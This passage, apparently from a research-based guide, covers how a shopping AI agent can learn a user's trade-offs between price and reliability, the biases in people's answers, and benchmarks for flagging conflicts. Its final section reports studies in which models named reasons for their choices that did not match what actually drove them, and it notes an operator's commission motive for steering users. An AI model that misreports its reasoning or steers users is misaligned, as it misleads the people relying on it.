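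The researchers asked so many questions because they wanted weights that would remain useful as hospitals, patients and policies changed. They used the average weights to design a new allocation policy. An agent choosing among three machines can ask far fewer questions.

### Compared with swing weighting

The methods differ in how much they demand of the user and in what the agent has at the end:

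| Method | What the user provides | What the agent learns | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices at breakpoints | One or two yes-or-no answers for A, B and C | A range for the rate | Two criteria and known options |
| Indifference and pricing out | One amount for each criterion except price | A dollar rate for each criterion | A few criteria that the user can price |
| Even swaps | One amount per swap | The best option | Fewer than 10 options |
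| Swing weighting | A ranking and points for each swing | A full set of weights | Many criteria or changing options |
| PAPRIKA | About 25 choices for five criteria at three levels | Points for every level | Decisions that recur for years |

Indifference questions and swing weighting both need roughly one numerical answer per criterion, but indifference answers are already in dollars, so the agent doesn't have to convert them.

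Evidence is mixed on which method's weights to trust. In Fischer's experiments, trade-off weights responded to the ranges at least as well as swing weights did. In *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, 200 people used four methods to weight criteria for choosing a nuclear waste site. Trade-off questions gave the least consistent answers. Swing weights agreed fairly well with weights from direct ratios, while pricing out gave results unlike the others. But pricing out came closest to the weights of managers at the US Department of Energy who worked on such sites. The paper recommends asking trade-off questions interactively, so that people can correct inconsistencies, and combining them with pricing out.

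Agreement with managers is a sensible test for decisions about nuclear waste, but it is harder to apply to buying a dishwasher, because no expert knows how much a buyer should pay for a quieter one. The recommendation to ask interactively is easier to apply, because an agent can check each answer as it arrives.

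## Handling unreliable answers and refusals to trade

People's answers about trade-offs are biased in predictable ways. The answers depend on the starting value a question gives, how finely it divides the criteria and whether it asks for a choice or a price. Repeating the same kind of question won't reveal the bias, since the new answer will probably be biased in the same direction. Some users have no trade-off rate until someone explains what is at stake, and others refuse to trade at all.

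### Where the question starts

People who adjust a number from a starting point tend to stop too soon, which psychologists call anchoring. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) describes an experiment in which people estimated the length of the Mississippi. Their guesses averaged about 700 miles when they first read that it was more than 200 miles long, and about 10,000 miles when they first read that it was less than 20,000 miles long.

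Trade-off questions have starting points too. Sun and colleagues asked 336 people about apartments that differed in rent (€600 to €1,500 a month), commute (5 to 15 km) and distance to the shops (100 to 500 metres). Rent mattered most to most of them. Using the most important criterion as the yardstick, the researchers asked how far the rent would have to fall from €1,500 to be worth as much as the shortest commute. Using the least important, they asked how far the commute would have to fall from 15 km to be worth as much as having the shops nearby. If people stop adjusting from the starting value too soon, the commute looks less valuable in the rent question and more valuable in the shops question.

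The average weights shifted in just this way:

| Yardstick | Most important criterion | Middle criterion | Least important criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important criterion | 0.592 | 0.272 | 0.135 |
| Least important criterion | 0.553 | 0.331 | 0.116 |
| Both | 0.581 | 0.299 | 0.116 |

When Sun and colleagues used the first two sets of weights to rank five made-up apartments, the rankings differed on the order of one or two of the ten possible pairs, on average. They recommend asking both ways and fitting one set of weights to all the answers. The result falls between the extremes, but most compromises would, and nobody knows the participants' true weights. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the answers conflict than that the compromise is accurate.

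A bias of this kind could change which dishwasher the agent buys. Suppose the user who gave failure risk 100 points, price 70 and delivery 20 was exactly right. If the agent asks how far the risk would have to fall from 18% to match a price cut from $690 to $380, the right answer is 8.9%. If the user stops at 10%, price gets only 62 points and C beats B by $47. The agent could instead ask how far the price would have to fall from $690 to match getting the machine eight days sooner. The right answer is about $601. If the user stops at $620, price gets 89 points and B beats C by $19.

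The agent's own suggestions also serve as starting points for the user's answers. If it writes "I assumed $24 per point, but what would you say?", it will probably get answers near $24. To learn the rate, it should ask before naming a figure.

Round numbers cause a related problem. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, found that people often pick numbers that reflect little more than the order of their criteria. A person who starts by giving the least important of four criteria 10 points might continue with 20, 40 and 70. If the same person starts by giving the most important criterion 100 points, they might continue with 90, 80 and 70. The top criterion has half the total weight in the first case and 29% in the second.

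Verbal judgments of importance are no more reliable than numerical ones. Pöyhönen reports that people described one criterion as "strongly more important" than another about equally often whether the phrase stood for a ratio of 5 or 2.33. If a user says "reliability matters much more", the agent should therefore record which criterion ranks higher and not turn the phrase into a fixed ratio.

### How finely the question divides a criterion

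People tend to give a criterion more weight when a question lists its parts separately. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) had people weight three objectives described by three to six attributes in total. Under several methods, people gave more weight to the objectives described in more detail, though the effect was somewhat smaller when they judged whole options.

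In one of Pöyhönen's experiments, the average weight of a criterion rose from about 0.5 to 0.64 when the question split it into four parts and the competing criterion into two. The effect varied widely between people. One person gave the criterion almost the same weight in both versions, 0.77 and 0.79, and for some people splitting a criterion lowered its weight.

*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* explains the effect as another case of anchoring, in which people start from equal weights and adjust them too little. With price and failure risk as the only criteria, equal weights imply $23.85 per point of risk, and the agent buys B. If the agent lists leaks, pump failures and electronic faults separately, a user who weights all four criteria equally puts three quarters of the total on reliability. The rate rises to about $72, and the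 agent buys C. If the agent instead split price into purchase price, delivery charge and installation, the rate would fall to about $8, and the agent would buy A.

Most people do adjust. A shift from 0.5 to 0.64, as in Pöyhönen's averages, would raise the rate only to about $42, which still leads to B. But *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis* (Hämäläinen and Alaja, 2008) reports a much stronger effect in a real case about regulating a lake and river system. For nearly all the local residents, a criterion's total weight grew in proportion to the number of its parts. Most of the university students avoided the bias. Shoppers seem more likely to resemble the residents, who were not studying decision methods.

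Warning people about the effect does not reliably prevent it. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, review experiments in which the effect appeared even though the researchers had told people to avoid it. They also analysed 61 environmental and energy decisions and found signs of a related bias when people weighted broad headings first and then divided each heading's weight among its parts. A part under a heading with few parts then tends to get more weight than one under a heading with many, because it shares the heading's weight with fewer others.

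A similar effect occurs when people choose between gambles for real money. When Guhling and Römeis (2026), in *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk*, divided one possible outcome into two table entries, the share of people choosing the option that did better in that outcome rose by about 19.5 percentage points. Further splits added less. Guhling and Römeis argue that the position of the entries matters too.

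The agent can protect against splitting by asking about the whole criterion first and checking that the parts add up. Suppose a user would pay $300 to go from 18 failures in 100 to 5, but $150 each, or $450 in total, to avoid the leaks, pump failures and electronic faults that make up the difference. These answers imply $23 and $35 per percentage point. Both rates lead to B, so the agent doesn't need to resolve the contradiction. If the rates were on opposite sides of a breakpoint, it would have to show the user both totals.

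### Choosing one way and pricing another

People also contradict themselves when they choose between options in one question and set a price in another. Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022), in *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, asked 1,217 Swedish adults to compare two cancer treatments. One cost a million kronor per patient and killed 1% of those who received it. The other killed nobody, and participants filled in the cost that would make it as attractive as the first. Later in the survey, they had to choose between the two treatments at that cost.

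If those costs were accurate, the choices should have split about evenly. Instead, 90% chose the safer treatment. In a second scenario, about a treatment that paralysed 2% of patients, 94% did. Among specialists in setting health-care priorities, the figures were 81% and 86%. This is called the prominence effect. When people choose, they favour the option that is better on the criterion that seems most important or easiest to defend.

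The results exclude participants who didn't price the safer treatment above the riskier one, and in the cancer scenario that was almost half of the sample. The choices also don't prove that the prices were right. Someone who started from a million kronor and didn't go high enough would have priced the safer treatment too low, and so would have had good reason to choose it.

The pattern extends to ordinary purchases described by price and quality. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* found that people favoured the option that was better on the main criterion more often when they chose between options than when they stated values in money. This may be partly because answering in dollars draws attention to dollars. In *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, Slovic, Griffin and Tversky describe two bets, a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and an 11 in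 36 chance of winning $16. Most people choose the first, and most demand a higher price to sell the second. About half do both, contradicting themselves, and an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino found the same pattern.

For the dishwasher, a yes-or-no question probably favours the criterion the user cares about most, and a question about dollars probably favours price. Suppose a user says that a machine with B's failure risk would be as good as A if it cost $480. That values each point of failure risk at $10, which makes A the better choice. The same user then agrees to pay $140 more for B, which implies a value of at least $14 per point. The agent can't tell from the answers alone which one to believe.

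An agent can't settle conflicts between weighting methods by trusting the one that gives more consistent answers. *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, a 1991 study of nuclear waste sites, found that people's rankings agreed well with their own numbers under the ratio and swing methods. But it questions whether these weights are useful, because they matched the site managers' weights poorly. Users can therefore be consistently wrong, so an agent shouldn't treat consistent answers as proof of a true trade-off rate.

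### Users who have no rate to report

These methods assume that the user has at least a rough trade-off rate to report. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that many users don't have one, because they know too little about what they are buying. Someone new to hiking can't tell an agent how deep the lugs on a boot's sole should be, and may not know that the depth matters.

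Their model of such users, CoPref, sorts features by the help a person needs before forming a preference. It borrows its categories from information economics:

| Type of feature | What the user needs | Possible dishwasher example |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A question | Price |
| Experience | Examples to react to | Rack layout |
| Credence | An explanation | Drying method |

Saracay and colleagues tested the idea on 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once, and 44% asked for both examples and explanations. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. Apart from gender, no feature fell into the same category for everyone, so an agent can't rely on a fixed list of features that need explaining.

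The study is small, and it counted any written preference as a success. It doesn't show that these preferences lasted or led to better purchases.

The researchers then built CoShop, a benchmark with 300 simulated shoppers based on real people's records of clothes, films and books. Each shopper has one target, the last item the real person bought or rated highly. The shopper starts aware of only a few preferences and becomes aware of others when the agent gives the right kind of help. After up to five turns of conversation, the agent searches the catalogue and recommends five items, and it succeeds if the shopper picks the target.

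| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

No model scored above 56% in any category. Searching was not the main obstacle for the stronger models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it received every preference at the start, but 27.6% when it had to learn them through conversation. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% when a question was enough to reveal any preference, but 27.7% when preferences about some features emerged only after examples or explanations.

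The models asked many questions and showed examples, but none explained technical features without being asked. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns and used a fifth of its questions to confirm things shoppers had already said. Its five recommendations included the target for 65% of the clothes shoppers, but only 56% picked it, partly because some didn't know enough to recognise it.

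GPT-4.1 Mini's average rose from 36% to 46% when the researchers replaced the models' descriptions of items with complete ones during the conversation. Giving models the shoppers' past ratings didn't help.

The scores probably exaggerate how badly real shoppers would fare. A shopper who picks an almost identical sweater from a catalogue of about 27,000 to 39,000 items counts as a failure. The researchers also used purchase records to infer which features needed which kind of help, a rough method that classed "waterproof" as an experience feature for every clothes shopper. The difference between GPT-5.2's two averages is more informative than either score, because the shoppers differed only in the help they needed.

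A dishwasher buyer may be unable to say what 10 fewer failures per 100 machines are worth without knowing what a failure involves. Before asking, the agent could explain that a typical repair costs $200 and leaves the household washing up by hand for a week. For noise, it could compare each machine with the user's current one. If the user still has no view, the agent should state its assumption instead of pressing for a number.

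### When an explanation becomes steering

An agent that helps a user form a preference also influences that preference. Before asking about failure risk, it could describe a flooded kitchen or what else $170 would buy. Both descriptions can be accurate and still lead the user to choose different machines. The splitting experiments suggest that describing reliability in more detail can by itself increase the weight users give it, and an operator that earns a percentage commission has a reason to do that.

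Consistency checks can't detect this kind of influence. A user who has just read three paragraphs about leaks may sincerely want C and say so however the agent phrases the question. CoShop can't detect it either, because the target item fixes everything a simulated shopper wants. An agent can bring out those preferences but can't change them, as it could with a real shopper.

Saying nothing also influences the choice. A user who doesn't know what a breakdown involves will probably judge the machines by price, the one criterion that needs no explanation. The obstetrician in *Montgomery* also withheld information to keep a patient from making what seemed the wrong choice, and the court rejected that reasoning. An agent that risks steering the user should therefore explain carefully rather than leave the user uninformed.

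The agent can describe both sides of the trade-off in similar detail, use the same units throughout and give its recommendation last. An operator can test for steering by showing half of its users the price first and the other half the failure rates first. If many more people buy C in one group, the order is shaping their preferences. Nobody can say which group chose correctly, because many users had no settled preference before they read the message. The operator can at least make sure that it doesn't choose the order to earn more commission.

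The agent should also be careful about reusing a preference it helped form. A trade-off rate that a user gave just after reading about leaks is weaker evidence of what they will want in the next purchase than one they volunteered.

### When the user refuses to trade

Suppose the dishwasher buyer adds, "I won't buy from a company that uses forced labour." The agent finds an audit reporting forced labour at a supplier to the company that makes B and D. The makers of A and C have clean audits.

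Baron and Spranca (1997) call commitments like this protected values, which people say they wouldn't give up for any amount of something else, especially money. Tetlock and colleagues (2000) call it a taboo trade-off when people exchange something they hold sacred for something ordinary, such as a life for cash. They argue that people can find it offensive even to consider such an exchange. Persson and colleagues note that health is sometimes a value of this kind.

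The standard trade-off question would be "How much extra would you pay to avoid forced labour?" Some users would reasonably take offence at the implication that their objection has a price. The answers could also mislead the agent. A user who types "$0" in protest would appear not to care about forced labour, and the agent might buy B. If a user typed "a million dollars" and the agent estimated that C's maker was one percentage point more likely than A's to have an undiscovered problem, it would add $10,000 to C's price and buy A, however often A broke down.

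The agent can ask about the rule instead:

> "An audit found forced labour at a supplier to B's manufacturer. Should I exclude that manufacturer? That would leave A at $380, with about 18 failures in 100, and C at $690, with about 5 in 100."

The user can see what they would give up by following the rule without assigning it a dollar value. If the answer is "Leave it out whatever the others cost", the rule is a hard limit. The agent removes B and D, and the only trade-off left is whether 13 fewer failures in 100 are worth $310. If the answer is "I'd rather avoid it, but not if the alternatives are much worse", the rule is a strong preference, and the agent can ask the user to choose between B and C as whole machines.

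When the reply is unclear, the agent can ask what to do if no machine meets the requirement. A user with a hard limit would buy nothing or wait, while a user with a strong preference would want the least bad machine. This answer is better evidence than the user's original wording, since people often say "must" when they mean "would like".

The agent should ask only when the answer could change the purchase. In one CoShop conversation, GPT-5.2 asked a shopper how strict each of their preferences for a film was, including whether mystery was "a hard requirement", when it could have searched for films that met them all.

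A hard limit also needs a definition. The user might want it to cover only the maker's own factories or every supplier, and might or might not accept a company that nobody has audited. If the agent treats unaudited companies as acceptable, it should say so whenever that affects the choice. It should also report what an audit found, not just the grade. Marttunen and colleagues describe an experiment in which people gave too much weight to emissions, an indirect measure, compared with the illness they caused. They also cite evidence that social and environmental goals can get extra weight, particularly when their consequences are unclear.

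A common reply is that people relax some refusals when questioned, because many state a principle more absolutely than they hold it. A user who rules out forced labour at any price may still accept a small chance that an audit missed something, since no maker can prove that none of its suppliers use it. On this view, an agent that takes every "never" literally will sometimes make users pay for a rule they would have relaxed. For example, at a rate of $30 per point, buying C instead of B leaves the user $80 worse off on price and failure risk.

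The experiment by Persson and colleagues only partly supports this reply. More than half of the participants put a usable price on a 1% risk of death, so many people will answer such questions. But nearly all of them then chose the safer treatment at that price, so the figure was a poor guide to their choices. Likewise, a user who names an amount for forced labour only after several questions may just want the questions to stop.

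The agent should treat an apparent refusal to trade as a hard limit, show the user once what it costs, and accept the answer. If the refusal was only a strong preference, the user may overpay, but can relax the limit after seeing the cost. An agent that treats a hard limit as a preference may buy something the user considers wrong, and no saving makes up for that.

### Checking an answer before acting on it

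For ordinary trade-offs, the agent can ask about the same exchange in two forms, such as a choice and a price, or with two yardsticks. The two questions need to differ enough that the user doesn't just repeat the earlier answer. Persson and colleagues put unrelated questions between their two tasks, but an agent would annoy people by doing that. It could change the machines in the question instead.

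Double-checking every trade-off takes too many questions. If the agent compares the other criteria only with the most important one, it needs two questions for three criteria and nine for ten. Sun and colleagues' two-way method needs three questions for three criteria and 17 for ten. The agent should ask an extra question only when the trade-off could change the purchase.

When two answers point to different machines, the agent can play back the consequences. For the user who priced reliability at $10 per point and then agreed to pay $140 more for B, it could write:

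> "Your answers point to different machines. You could buy A and keep $140, or buy B and cut the chance of a failure within five years from 18 in 100 to 8 in 100. Which would you prefer?"

This is another choice question, so the user's answer may still favour reliability. Mentioning the $140 the user would keep should make the price harder to overlook. If the user picks B, the agent can buy it, since the user has now seen the conflict.

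The agent can also accept a range, as in imprecise swing weighting, and can sometimes buy even when the range doesn't settle which option is best. In the delivery example, price got either 62 or 89 points depending on the yardstick, with C ahead by $47 in one case and B ahead by $19 in the other. Within that range, the user could lose at most $19 by getting C, which is less than 3% of C's price, so the agent can buy C without asking anything else. If the operator earns more on C than on B, the agent still has to tell the user how close the decision was.

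## Testing whether an agent flags what it should

An operator can't tell from a few good conversations whether its agent raises trade-offs reliably. The agent might ask a sensible question about dishwashers and then buy a laptop without mentioning a trade-off, or it might ask about everything. Two recent benchmarks measure parts of the problem. One tests whether AI models notice that a list of criteria doesn't settle a choice, and the other tests whether they ask about missing facts before they start work. Neither involves a purchase, but a test for purchasing agents can borrow from both.

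### Verdicts that the criteria don't support

Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to study judges, the models that grade other models' answers. If one answer is more complete, the other is shorter, and the judge has no weights for those criteria, naming a winner means favoring one criterion over the other without disclosing it.

The answers solve small problems, such as which of 66 and 11 is larger. Each answer passes or fails on five criteria: the right result, two required supporting facts, the right format, a word limit and a required word. Software writes each answer to fit a chosen pattern of passes and fails, then checks the text against that pattern, so the researchers know which pairs conflict. In one pair, both answers give 66, but the first exceeds the word limit and the second omits a supporting fact. The 4,200 pairs include 1,345 conflicts like this one. In another 2,566 pairs,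 one answer passes every criterion the other passes and at least one more. In the remaining 289, both answers pass the same criteria.

In the main test, six open-weight models with reasoning turned off didn't see the answers at all. They saw only which answer was ahead on each criterion, along with a complete rule: name a winner only if it is ahead somewhere and behind nowhere, call a conflict undetermined, and don't use weights or majority votes. All six models got every dominated pair and every equal pair right. They still named a winner in many of the conflicts:

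| Model | Conflicts with an unsupported winner |
|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.9% |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 10.4% |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 17.6% |
| Phi-4-14B | 22.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.7% |
| GLM-4-9B | 81.1% |

A test without conflicts would have given all six a perfect score.

Pan and colleagues then swapped the order of the answers. Across the models, 577 choices stayed with the same answer after the swap, and all of them favored the answer that was ahead on more criteria, even though the prompt had banned deciding by majority vote. Many other choices depended on the order. Mistral named a winner only when the answer ahead on more criteria came first.

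Reasoning almost eliminated these errors. When three models reasoned before answering, they named an unsupported winner in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. But they still had the explicit rule, which shoppers don't write. GPT-6.1-sol, a stronger model, read the full answers with and without the rule. With the rule, it never named a winner in 400 presentations of a conflict. Without the rule, it named one in 176 (44%), although "undetermined" was still available. In 119 of the 400 presentations (29.8%), it named a winner without giving a reason for putting one criterion ahead of another. The two prompts also asked for different output formats, which may explain part of the difference.

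GPT-6.1-sol had not overlooked the conflicts. Its own scores showed one in all 176 cases, and in 52 it printed only the scores and a verdict. How often it named a winner depended heavily on how many criteria favoured each side:

| Criteria for and against | Share of conflicts with a winner |
|---|---|
| 1 against 1 | 5% |
| 2 against 1 | 66% |
| 3 against 1 | 83% |
| 4 against 1 | 96% |

If a purchasing agent behaved the same way, it would nearly always notice that price and failure risk alone don't settle the choice of dishwasher. If delivery were added, C would beat B on two of the three criteria, and the agent would often buy C without flagging the trade-off, even though the user in the swing-weighting example cared least about delivery. Listing leaks, pump failures and electronic faults separately would count reliability three times instead of once, so splitting a criterion can change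 the result of a majority vote, just as it influences people's choices.

### Conflicts in real answers

GPT-6.1-sol gave reasons more often when it graded real answers from MultiPref, the set of human judgements used earlier to test weights learned from people's choices. It gave a reason for 29 of its 36 verdicts on conflicts it had reported. But on the pairs where four people all saw a conflict, it named a winner in 16 of 45 presentations, even with the explicit rule. Each time, it had correctly applied the rule to its own scores, which showed one answer dominating. Three smaller models did this more often, in 54% to 86% of presentations. An agent that misreads a repair survey could miss a real trade-off in the same way, and no instruction about flagging would prevent that.

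Pan and colleagues also applied weights directly to people's own ratings, without the judge. In HUMAINE, a second set of human judgements, people compared AI models on four criteria and named an overall winner. Dominance settled 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons and contradicted the person's overall choice in 0.9% of the settled cases where they made one. Restricting the weights to between 0.20 and 0.40 settled another 756 comparisons, but 3.9% of these verdicts were wrong.

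Learning the weights from each person's earlier choices was riskier. The 15% error rate in the MultiPref test came from up to four choices per person, and using more didn't reduce it:

| Earlier choices used per person (at most) | Errors in newly settled cases | People whose choices no weights fitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 61 (8%) | 0 |
| 2 | 12 of 89 (13%) | 1 |
| 4 | 16 of 106 (15%) | 2 |
| 8 | 16 of 95 (17%) | 4 |

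The differences between rows are small enough to be due to chance. With four choices, the error rate over all the settled cases was still only 1.2%, because dominance had settled most of them. A single average could hide a similar problem in an operator's agent, so the operator should score the conflicts separately.

Some of this method carries over to purchases, including the mix of conflicts and controls, the swapped order and the separate count of unstated reasons. The definition of success doesn't carry over, because a judge can stop at "undetermined" but the user still has to choose a dishwasher. TradeoffBench also doesn't measure the size of a conflict, because every criterion is pass or fail. It would treat a choice between saving $2 and getting a machine a day sooner just like the choice between A and C. It also counts "this answer meets more criteria" as a stated reason, which wouldn't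 help a user decide whether B is worth $140 more than A.

### Facts that agents don't ask about

Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Optimize*, tested whether agents ask before they act. Their benchmark, OR-Clarify, contains 100 business planning problems, such as routing couriers or scheduling production, that an agent has to turn into a mathematical model. The request omits some facts, and a fact counts only if it could change the model. If P is the request, c is a plausible way of filling in what it omits and φ(P, c) is the structure of the resulting model, the request is complete when:

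|{φ(P, c) : c is plausible given P}| = 1

Every plausible answer leads to the same model structure, so the choice of model is robust in the same way a choice of machine can be. For example, a request that mentions 15,000 available production hours already implies a limit on capacity, but mentioning demand for 1,000 units doesn't settle whether the factory must meet it on time or can deliver some units late.

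To build a case, Ge and colleagues start with a complete problem, break it into single facts and hide about half of those that could change the model. They then label each of the 178 hidden facts by severity:

- P0 facts change the problem itself, such as whether a courier must return to the depot (75 facts).
- P1 facts leave the model incomplete or materially wrong, such as whether there is a penalty for unmet demand (83 facts).
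- P2 facts are secondary, such as whether a vehicle's schedule can run past midnight (20 facts).

A simulated user knows the hidden facts but answers only what the agent asks. A language model then reads the conversation and checks which of those facts the agent's questions identified. Vague catch-all questions get no credit. The model also records a silent assumption when the agent treats one value of an unconfirmed fact as settled, for example by stating that every courier returns to the depot. Listing the fact as unresolved doesn't count as a silent assumption.

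These are the results when the agents offered multiple-choice answers with room for a correction:

| Model | Runs that recovered every P0 and P1 fact | Silent assumptions per run | Questions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 43% | 0.71 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45% | 0.66 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51% | 0.69 | 2.4 |
| Opus 4.8 | 58% | 0.46 | 2.9 |

None of these models is among the newest, but even the best missed an important fact in about four runs out of ten.

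Ge and colleagues also developed InterOPT, a method that keeps a running list of gaps in the request and ties each question to one of them. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, it raised full recovery from 51% to 67.5% and cut silent assumptions to 0.37 per run, but it also raised the number of questions from 2.4 to 10. That many questions may be reasonable for a factory schedule, but few people would answer them to buy a dishwasher.

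When the agent asked open questions instead, InterOPT asked only 4.8, but full recovery reached just 54%. A simpler interview method adapted from a system called ORPilot reached 58% with about the same number of questions. InterOPT's main problem was stopping too soon. It declared itself ready in nearly every run, and the judge found that it had done so prematurely in 40.6% of all runs. The method lets the language model end the interview even when the list still contains open gaps. A purchasing agent can avoid this by continuing to ask until the choice no longer depends on the rate.

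Every OR-Clarify case has at least one hidden fact, so asking nothing is never the right response. The severity labels also don't measure how much harm a wrong guess would do, so a purchasing test needs to measure regret, meaning how much worse the agent's choice is than the best available option.

Agents may also be better at asking about limits than about trade-offs. *FDE-Bench* (2026) gave 18 systems underspecified business requests. The systems' questions covered 72.6% of the missing rules about constraints but only 56.6% of the missing scoring conventions, the category that seems closest to a weighting of criteria. When the two categories were compared within the same requests, the gap was 12.5 points and its confidence interval included zero, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Only GPT-6-Astra directed more of its useful questions at scoring than at constraints.

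### A test for purchasing agents

Shopping benchmarks often avoid trade-offs because a single best product makes scoring easy. In *CAVEAT* (2026), the best product wins on every preference. Its graded score is zero for any purchase that breaks a hard requirement. Otherwise, it rates the product on each preference, from 0 at the required level to 1 at the best available level, and averages the squares of those ratings. This works when one product is best on everything. But if the worst levels in the dishwasher table served as the required levels, A and C would score 0.50 and B would score 0.45, even though B is the best machine at a rate of $30 per point. A benchmark that used this score for real conflicts would therefore apply its own unstated weighting.

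A better test would give the agent similar cases that call for different behaviour. The request is always "a reliable dishwasher at a good price", and B is always on the list at $520 with a failure risk of 8%:

| Case | What changes | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Dominated options | A costs $580 instead of $380, and C's risk is 9% instead of 5% | Buy B without a flag |
| Robust choice | The usual A and C, but earlier remarks put the user's rate between $30 and $50 per point | Buy B without a flag |
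| True conflict | The usual A and C, and no earlier remarks | Ask, or state the assumption before paying |

The last two cases show the same machines, so an agent can't pass by reacting to the prices alone. The test should also include conflicts too small to mention, such as the choice between the two shops whose prices for B differ by $2. Otherwise an agent that flagged every conflict would look ideal.

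In the conflict case, each simulated user has a hidden rate, for example $5 in a quarter of the runs, $30 in half and $100 in the other quarter. If the rate were always $30, an agent that silently bought B every time would have no regret. The rate has to vary across the breakpoints to show whether the agent learned the rate or just guessed well.

The operator then needs four scores:

- missed flags: the share of true conflicts in which the agent paid without asking or stating its assumption;
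- needless flags: the share of other cases in which it raised the trade-off anyway;
- regret: the average loss in dollars at the user's hidden rate;
- questions: the average number per purchase.

*When and What to Ask* (2026) measures the first two in a similar way, by the share of vague tasks on which a model asks and the share of clear tasks on which it answers directly. For the last, *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate phones, has a sensible rule for counting questions. It counts "A, B or C?" as one question because the options concern one decision, but counts a message asking for a budget, a colour and a delivery date as three.

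Here is how five imaginary agents would score on equal numbers of the three main cases:

| Agent | Missed flags | Needless flags | Average regret in true conflicts | Questions per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always buys B silently | 100% | 0% | $55 | 0 |
| Always asks "A, B or C?" | 0% | 100% | $0 | 1 |
| In conflicts, asks which criterion matters more, then buys A or C | 0% | 0% | $60 | 0.33 |
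| In conflicts, states its assumption and buys B | 0% | 0% | $27.50 | 0 |
| In conflicts, asks "A, B or C?" | 0% | 0% | $0 | 0.33 |

The third agent has perfect scores for flagging but still does worse than the silent one. The calculation assumes that users with a $5 rate answer "price", those with a $100 rate answer "reliability", and those with a $30 rate split evenly. The agent then buys A or C for people who should have B, and they lose $120 on average. The fourth agent's score assumes that users can switch machines for free and that half of them read the message.

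Tests of shopping agents also show that the number of questions an agent asks is, by itself, a poor measure of whether it flags what it should. In *EComAgentBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 asked the user something in every task, usually at the start, while models such as Opus and Kimi asked in only 10% to 20% of tasks and searched much more before asking. The models that asked early did no better on requirements the user had not stated.

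The test should use many products, because running the dishwasher case a hundred times would reveal little about how the agent handles laptops. Each list should also be shown in more than one order. *A Cue's Hidden Price* found such a strong preference for the first option that it recommends controlling for order in any test based on choices. A hundred different conflicts give a rough estimate of how often the agent misses a flag. If it misses 10 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 6% to 17%.

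The operator should also record which pages the agent opened and what failure rates it noted, because the score for missed flags doesn't distinguish between causes that need different fixes. An agent that never looked up the failure rates needs to research better, one that misread them needs better fact-checking, and one that had the right figures but didn't flag the trade-off needs a better rule for flagging.

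### Who plays the user

Language models usually play the user in such tests, because hiring people for thousands of conversations is expensive. Here, for the simulated user's most important replies, software can calculate which machine is best at the user's hidden rate, so the language model only has to put that choice into words. People can then check a sample of the replies. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use everyday apps, reviewers found mistakes in only four of 312 simulated replies.

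The simulated user shouldn't grade the agent, though. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a user who wanted a name, logo, description and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered files and another delivered only prompts, but the simulated user was about equally pleased with both. A simulated dishwasher buyer might also thank an agent for buying the wrong machine. Regret is calculated from the hidden rate, so it doesn't depend on how pleased the user sounds.

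Simulated users also behave differently from people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that they were more polite and asked more questions, and that they were especially poor stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A fixed hidden rate is also a simplification. Saracay and colleagues point out that real people may need several rounds of help to form a preference, and may later revise one that seemed settled. An agent that does well with simulated users therefore still needs to be tested with real people.

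*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) has a useful survey question for trials with real people, on whether they felt the agent asked too few clarifying questions, too many or about the right number. The answers can reveal needless flags but will miss many cases where the agent should have flagged a trade-off and didn't, because a buyer who never heard about machine A has no reason to complain. After the purchase, the operator could look for these cases by showing people the machines the agent passed over and asking whether they would have chosen one.

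### Stated weights and actual choices

Stating an assumed rate helps the user only if the agent's choices follow it. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) addresses this problem by distinguishing, as economists do, between the preferences a model states when asked and those its choices reveal.

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) compared the two. They tested four small models, including GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning. In one set of problems, a model chose between two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, durability and how well patients keep taking them. Neither drug was better on all four. In the same reply as its choice, the model named the attribute that had mattered most.

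Freedman and Toni estimated each model's weights from 400 such problems and used them to predict its choices on 100 new ones. The predictions were right 80.4% of the time, so the models chose fairly systematically. But the attribute a model named matched the one its estimated weights indicated in only 61.0% of cases. Some mismatches were near ties between attributes. In the quarter of cases where one attribute led most clearly, only 11% were mismatches.

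To see which account was more accurate, the researchers removed one attribute at a time from 314 mismatches. The model's choice changed in 59% of cases when they removed the attribute that the estimated weights pointed to, and in 36% when they removed the one the model had named. The model's choices were therefore better evidence of what drove its decisions than its explanations were.

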